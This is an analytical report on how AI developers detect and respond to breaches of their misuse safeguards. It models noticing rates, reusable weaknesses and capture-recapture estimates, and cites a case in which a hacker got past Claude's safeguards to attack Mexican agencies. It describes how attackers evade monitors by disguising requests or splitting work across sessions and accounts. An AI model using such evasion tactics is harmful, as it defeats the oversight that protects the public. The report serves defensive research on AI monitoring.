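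An open channel will also attract many trivial reports, and checking capability gain first limits the work they create. Suppose 180 of 200 reports describe breaches that give attackers nothing new, checking for a gain takes an hour, and scoring the other axes takes five more. Grading every report in full would take 1,200 hours. Dropping the reports that show no gain after the first check would reduce that to 300 hours, which one person could do in about two months.

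## How do unnoticed breaches change the division of effort?

A developer can respond to a breach only if it knows about it. In December 2025 a hacker began using Claude to attack Mexican government agencies and continued for about a month. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the Israeli start-up Gambit Security discovered the attacks while searching online for traces of hacker activity. The evidence was publicly available and included long conversations between the hacker and Claude. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, stopped the activity and banned the accounts.

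Gambit said the hacker had stolen 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. It published this on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a commercial reason to make its findings sound dramatic. However, Anthropic confirmed that the hacker had got past Claude's safeguards. If Gambit had not come across those conversations, Anthropic might have found the hacker much later or not at all.

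### Why breaches go unnoticed

Some breaches go unnoticed because the answers look harmless. Every breach has already passed the automatic classifiers, and a larger, slower system may flag one later, but not if an honest engineer would have asked the same thing in the same words.

Better classifiers can therefore lower d, the share of breaches that the developer notices. In an invented example, 60 of 100 breaches are crude and 40 are well disguised. Monitoring finds 80 percent of the crude ones and 10 percent of the disguised ones, or 52 in all. Improved classifiers then stop 50 of the crude breaches, and the same monitoring finds only 12 of the 50 breaches that remain. The total has halved, but unnoticed breaches have fallen only from 48 to 38, and d has dropped from 52 to 24 percent.

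An attacker can also split the work so that no single conversation reveals its purpose. Many detection systems assume that a harmful request will be visible in one conversation, according to *Magnet* (2026). A monitor could keep a summary of earlier sessions, but in the paper's experiments this worked less well as harmless sessions diluted the signal. *Magnet* instead proposes a cumulative record of the parts of a dangerous capability that someone has obtained, which later harmless sessions can't dilute.

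Other attackers divide the work among several accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested ways of detecting such attacks in simulated traffic. They caught the attacks about 30 percent earlier by comparing accounts than by judging each conversation alone, though the advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew.

A developer can't make that comparison across companies on its own. The hacker in the Mexican case also turned to ChatGPT. Gambit said that ChatGPT had provided useful information, but OpenAI said that its models had refused. Whichever account is right, each company's records covered only part of the operation.

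The harm often appears later and elsewhere. Gambit named Mexico's national electoral institute among the victims, but the institute said it had identified no unauthorised access in recent months. Either Gambit was wrong or a large organisation had failed to notice a break-in to its own systems. Even a victim who discovers a theft may be unable to tell that the thief used an AI model, or which company's model it was, so no complaint reaches the developer.

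In other cases the evidence is in the developer's own records and nobody reads it. In the earlier example, checking every account that the alarm flagged took one person 14 weeks. If the developer deletes its records after 30 days, that person will have checked less than a third of the flagged accounts by then. An alarm that flags 90 percent of the guilty accounts then leads to action against only about 28 percent of them.

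Refusals are a warning sign that is easy to monitor, but a busy team might overlook them. Claude warned the Mexican hacker early on about signs of malicious intent, and it still refused some requests after the attacks had begun.

### What a better response is worth

In the formula for expected harm, the share of harm that remains after containment is 1 − d × r, where r is the share that the developer averts after noticing a breach. Suppose that more staff and faster bans could raise r from 0.5 to 1. The value of that improvement depends heavily on d.

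| Breaches noticed (d) | Harm left if the response averts half | Harm left if the response averts everything | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 85% | 70% | 18% |
| 60% | 70% | 40% | 43% |
| 90% | 55% | 10% | 82% |

If a developer notices only 30 percent of breaches, even a perfect response leaves 70 percent of the harm. The developer could get the same result by noticing 60 percent of breaches and keeping a response that prevents half the harm from each. It could then still learn to notice more breaches, whereas a perfect response can't be improved.

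In the formula, a lower d makes noticing more valuable relative to response, but only because it makes a better response less valuable. If the response averts half of the harm, each additional percentage point of d averts 0.5 percent of the harm that breaches would do without containment, whatever d was before. Each additional point of r averts 0.3 percent if the developer notices 30 percent of breaches, and 0.9 percent if it notices 90 percent.

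Unnoticed breaches do make prevention more valuable. Suppose there are 50 breaches a year, each of which would do $100,000 of damage, and containment averts half the damage from those the developer notices. Halving the number of breaches saves $2.1 million if the developer notices 30 percent of them and $1.4 million if it notices 90 percent, because containment would have averted more of the damage in the second case anyway. The calculation assumes that the share noticed, d, stays the same, although better prevention may lower it, as in the example of crude and disguised breaches.

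### One weakness, many uses

The formula treats each breach separately, but a single weakness can lead to many breaches. Suppose the developer notices each use of a weakness with probability d and repairs the weakness as soon as it notices. Let N be the average number of uses up to and including the first one it notices. Then

N = 1 + (1 − d) × N, which gives N = 1/d

People use the weakness at least once. The developer misses that first use with probability 1 − d, and can then expect N more uses, as many as it expected at the start. If d is 50 percent, people use the weakness twice on average. If d is 5 percent, they use it 20 times on average, and about one weakness in 20 is used more than 58 times.

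When people can reuse a weakness, raising d is more valuable if d is low. An increase of five percentage points cuts the average number of uses from 20 to 10 if d starts at 5 percent, but only from 2 to about 1.8 if it starts at 50 percent. A low d also makes prevention more valuable, because removing a weakness before anyone finds it prevents an average of 20 uses when d is 5 percent and 2 when d is 50 percent.

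Repairs take time, however. The next table assumes that people use the weakness ten more times after the developer notices it but before the repair is finished.

| Chance of noticing each use | Average number of uses | Uses prevented by halving the repair time | Uses prevented by doubling the chance of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 5 | 10 |
| 10% | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 12 | 5 | 1 |

A faster repair prevents five uses in every row, so a low d doesn't make response less valuable here, although it did for separate breaches. This is because the developer will eventually notice a weakness if people keep using it, but the weakness may disappear first. If a new model replaces the old one after each weakness has been used 30 times, a developer that notices 1 percent of uses will discover only about a quarter of the weaknesses in time to repair them.

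An average value of d can also be misleading. Suppose half of all weaknesses are obvious, and the developer notices 50 percent of their uses, while the other half are well hidden, and it notices only 1 percent. The average d is about 25 percent, which suggests four uses per weakness before the developer notices. The true average is 51, because people use each hidden weakness about 100 times before the developer notices. This developer would gain far more by noticing hidden weaknesses slightly more often than by perfecting its detection of obvious ones.

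### When prevention wins and when noticing wins

Noticing a breach does little to reduce harm if the harm is irreversible and the attacker needs only a few answers, because r is then small. If r is 10 percent, raising d from 30 to 90 percent reduces expected harm by only about 6 percent. Halving the pass probability of any preventive layer would halve it.

Prevention is also the better use of effort where d is hard to raise. A developer can't review conversations it has agreed not to store, and it can't tell a dangerous question from an identical innocent one by reading them. In those cases it has to rely on vetting its users and on classifiers that run during the conversation.

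Noticing breaches is more effective against long operations, because each answer gives the developer another chance to notice. Suppose the developer has a 5 percent chance of noticing any given answer. An attacker who needs 5 answers has a 77 percent chance of getting them all unnoticed, while one who needs 60 has less than a 5 percent chance. If the developer doubles its chance of noticing each answer to 10 percent, the first attacker's chance falls to 59 percent and the second's to about 0.2 percent.

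This assumes that each answer gives a fresh chance of detection. If the monitoring has a blind spot that covers the whole operation, the sixtieth answer is no more likely to raise an alarm than the first. The developer also needs to keep its records long enough.

A promise to respond quickly to a breach depends on how soon the developer notices it. Clymer and colleagues give their hypothetical developer one month to notice a growing risk and bring it under control, a figure they call an arbitrary placeholder. If someone uses a jailbreak once a day and the developer notices 2 percent of uses, it has only a 45 percent chance of noticing the jailbreak within 30 days, and it still has to fix the problem.

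The developer trains its safeguards on jailbreaks that its classifiers flag, people report on the internet or researchers submit for a reward. None of these sources helps with a jailbreak known only to the people using it, but the red team may find it without anyone catching an attacker.

### Learning from the breaches one knows about

The breaches a developer knows about tend to be the kinds it was already good at finding. Anthropic analysed the 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity and used the results to update its classifiers and look for further warning signs. This should help it catch more people who behave as those users did, but may do little against people who behave differently.

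Suppose that each year a model has 50 breaches through stolen logins and 200 through disguised requests. The developer notices 30 of the first kind (60 percent) and 10 of the second (5 percent). If it divides its effort in proportion to the breaches it notices, three quarters will go to stolen logins, which account for only a fifth of all breaches. If it also trains its monitoring mainly on the cases it has found, it will probably notice even more stolen logins the following year, which will make its choice seem correct.

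A count of zero, like Anthropic's count of cyber cases involving Fable or Mythos models, is also hard to interpret. A developer that notices 5 percent of breaches could have had 58 and still have about a one in 20 chance of noticing none. The same arithmetic limits what a developer can conclude when a red team finds nothing.

Learning from past attacks can work very well if the defender sees them all. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth and colleagues compare two defenders of a computer system. The proactive defender knows the whole system in advance but must choose one division of its budget and keep it. The reactive defender starts with no knowledge of the system and learns of a link, a route from one part to another, only when an attacker uses it.

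After each attack, the reactive defender increases the weight of the links the attacker used and divides the budget in proportion to the weights. For example, suppose two links start with equal weights and each attack multiplies the weight of the attacked link by 1.25. After five attacks on the same link, its share of the budget has risen from 50 to about 75 percent.

Barth and colleagues prove that the attacker's average profit against this defender approaches what he would earn against the best fixed plan. For ten links that are equally easy to defend, their formula limits the difference to 14 percent of the defence budget after 100 attacks and less than 4 percent after 1,000.

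Reacting can even be better than planning if the planner doesn't know what attackers want. Suppose ten targets look alike but only one is valuable. A planner who can't tell which one has to spread the budget evenly, and the attacker's return is then ten times what it would be if the planner knew. The reactive defender learns which target is valuable by watching where the attacks go. But Barth and colleagues warn against overreacting to the latest attack, and recommend considering all past attacks while giving older ones less weight.

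Their result requires that no single attack be catastrophic, because the defender needs another round to use what it has learned. It also requires that the defender be able to move its budget without penalty. An AI developer can only partly do this, since it can reassign general engineers within weeks but can't turn a virologist into an expert on identity fraud.

Finally, the defender has to see the attacks. Barth and colleagues don't model hidden attacks, but the consequences follow from their definitions. The reactive defender spends nothing on a link until it has seen an attack there, so an attacker who finds a link the defender can't observe can use it indefinitely at no cost. A defender that missed attacks at random would instead learn more slowly. If it saw 5 percent of attacks, it would need roughly 20,000 to learn what it would have learned from 1,000 visible ones. Breaches of AI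 safeguards probably don't go unnoticed at random, so links the defender can't observe are the greater worry.

A developer can also learn from the attempts it blocks, which are easier to record than breaches. But those are attempts its safeguards already recognise, so they have much the same bias.

In *The Iterated Weakest Link*, Böhme and Moore (2010) ask how much a defender should spend before the first attack. In their example, the defender faces 25 threats and knows what each defence costs, but has only a rough idea of which attack is cheapest for the attacker. The attacker knows exactly which is cheapest, always uses the cheapest attack the defender hasn't blocked, and stops when none is profitable.

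The table compares a defender who can invest only once with one who can add defences in later rounds. The uncertainty figure measures how far the attacker's real costs may differ from what the defender expects.

| Uncertainty | Initial defences, one chance | Initial defences, can add later | Rounds with an attack, one chance | Rounds with an attack, can add later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 11 | 0% | 0% |
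| 1 | 12 | 9 | 2.4% | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 7 | 100% | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 3 | 100% | 32.7% |

With moderate uncertainty, a defender who can add defences later starts with 9 defences, rather than the 12 it would buy if it had to choose them all at once. It suffers more attacks, but its security spending earns a return of 52.8 percent instead of 31.2 percent, because it learns from the attacks which defences are worth buying. With high uncertainty, a defender who can buy only once buys nothing, because it knows too little about where to invest.

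The plan with nine defences works because the defender sees each attack and blocks it afterwards. If the defender couldn't see the attacks, the cheapest one would keep working and the attacker could use it in every round. An AI developer that saved money on prevention because it expected to learn from breaches would have weaker safeguards and wouldn't learn how to improve them. Where breaches are hard to notice, a developer should choose its safeguards as if it had only one chance to choose them.

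Still, a developer shouldn't necessarily copy the zeros in the table, because Böhme and Moore count only the defender's own losses. They note that public policy may have to correct for the harm that weak security does to others. Most of the harm from AI misuse falls on people other than the developer, so the best choice for the company's finances may be far from the best one for society.

Böhme and Moore use British payment cards to illustrate how attackers move to the next weakest link. After banks introduced PINs, fraud in shops declined, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases made without the card present rose sharply. The banks didn't foresee how quickly criminals would adapt, but they could see the change in their own losses, and many introduced card readers for online transactions in response. When an AI model helps a thief, the loss doesn't appear in the developer's accounts,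 so the developer has to find another way to measure the breaches it doesn't notice.

### Estimating the number nobody saw

A developer can estimate its total number of breaches, including those it missed, if it has two independent ways of finding them. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and count the marked fish in a second catch.

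Suppose monitoring finds 40 breaches in a year, an independent audit finds 25, and 10 breaches are on both lists. Monitoring caught 10 of the audit's 25, or 40 percent. If it caught the same share of all breaches, then its 40 are 40 percent of the total:

total = 40 × 25 / 10 = 100

The two lists contain 55 different breaches, so about 45 remain unseen. The calculation also gives an estimate of 40 percent for d for the monitoring alone.

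The estimate is rough because it depends on a small overlap that could easily vary by chance. The total would have been about 143 if 7 breaches had been on both lists, and about 77 if 13 had been.

A more serious problem is that both methods may miss the same kind of breach. If there were another 100 breaches that neither could find, all three numbers would stay the same, and the estimate would be half the true total. The estimate is also too low, though by less, if the breaches that monitoring detects most easily are also the easiest for the auditor to find. It can be too high if the auditor searches mainly where the monitoring doesn't, or if nobody realises that two reports describe the same breach.

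If one conversation in a million contains a breach, an auditor picking conversations at random would have to read about 25 million of them to find 25 breaches. The audit therefore needs an automated reader, preferably one built on a different base model from the monitoring system's, so that it is less likely to miss the same breaches.

A developer could also compare sources it already has. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four ways the company identifies concerning activity: detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. If a developer recorded every source that reported a case, including those that reported it second, it could use the overlap between each pair of sources to estimate the total number of cases. Widely different estimates would suggest that some sources overlap more than chance would explain. But outsiders probably find large or careless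 operations most easily, like the one whose records Gambit came across, so quiet breaches may be missing from every list.

### Test breaches and old records

A more direct way to measure d is to plant breaches. Red-team members obtain forbidden help through ordinary-looking accounts, and the developer counts how many of these breaches its analysts discover without being warned. If the analysts find 20 out of 50, d is probably between about 28 and 54 percent. If they found 40 real breaches using the same monitoring, the total number of real breaches would then be between about 74 and 143.

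Planted breaches test every step of the process, including whether anyone reads the alarms, and they show how long it takes to notice a breach. The developer can also test stolen logins, disguised requests and work split between accounts separately, since an average across them could mislead. Someone outside the analysts' team needs a list of the test accounts, so that nobody reports a tester to the police. The testers should ask only for information they already have, so that the tests don't spread anything dangerous.

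Testers can plant only the kinds of breaches they think of, so this method will overestimate d if real attackers hide their work better. Outsiders could think of some breaches that the testers miss. A body like GAO, which tested four AI platforms without telling their developers, could also record which developers noticed and how soon.

Re-reading old conversations can reveal tricks that nobody thought to test. Whenever the developer trains a better classifier, it can run it over stored conversations to look for breaches the older one missed. The number of breaches it confirms is the minimum number that had gone unnoticed. The developer may also be able to ban the user or warn a victim, although some of the harm will already have happened.

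Rechecking a stored conversation may take more computing power than the original check. The Anthropic classifier that needs the least computing power reuses calculations the model makes while writing an answer, but a stored conversation normally contains only the text. To use that kind of classifier again, the developer would have to rerun the model over the conversation.

The developer also can't re-read conversations it has deleted. If it deletes them after 30 days and a new classifier arrives every 90, it can re-read only a third of the conversations since the last classifier. Keeping everything for 90 days would let it re-read them all, but would triple the number of private conversations that a thief or a dishonest employee could read.

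The developer can't avoid this by keeping only suspicious conversations, because re-reading is meant to find breaches that didn't look suspicious. It could instead keep a random tenth of all conversations for a year and delete the rest on schedule. This would catch few attackers. But if a new classifier found six breaches in the sample, the developer could estimate that there had been about 60 in all and use that estimate to guide its spending.

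The developer could also delete the conversations and keep only a cumulative record of which parts of a dangerous capability each user had obtained, adapting the approach in *Magnet*. This record could reveal slow operations long after the conversations were gone. But it would also be a lasting file of suspicions about people, most of them innocent, who would have little chance to correct it without the conversations.
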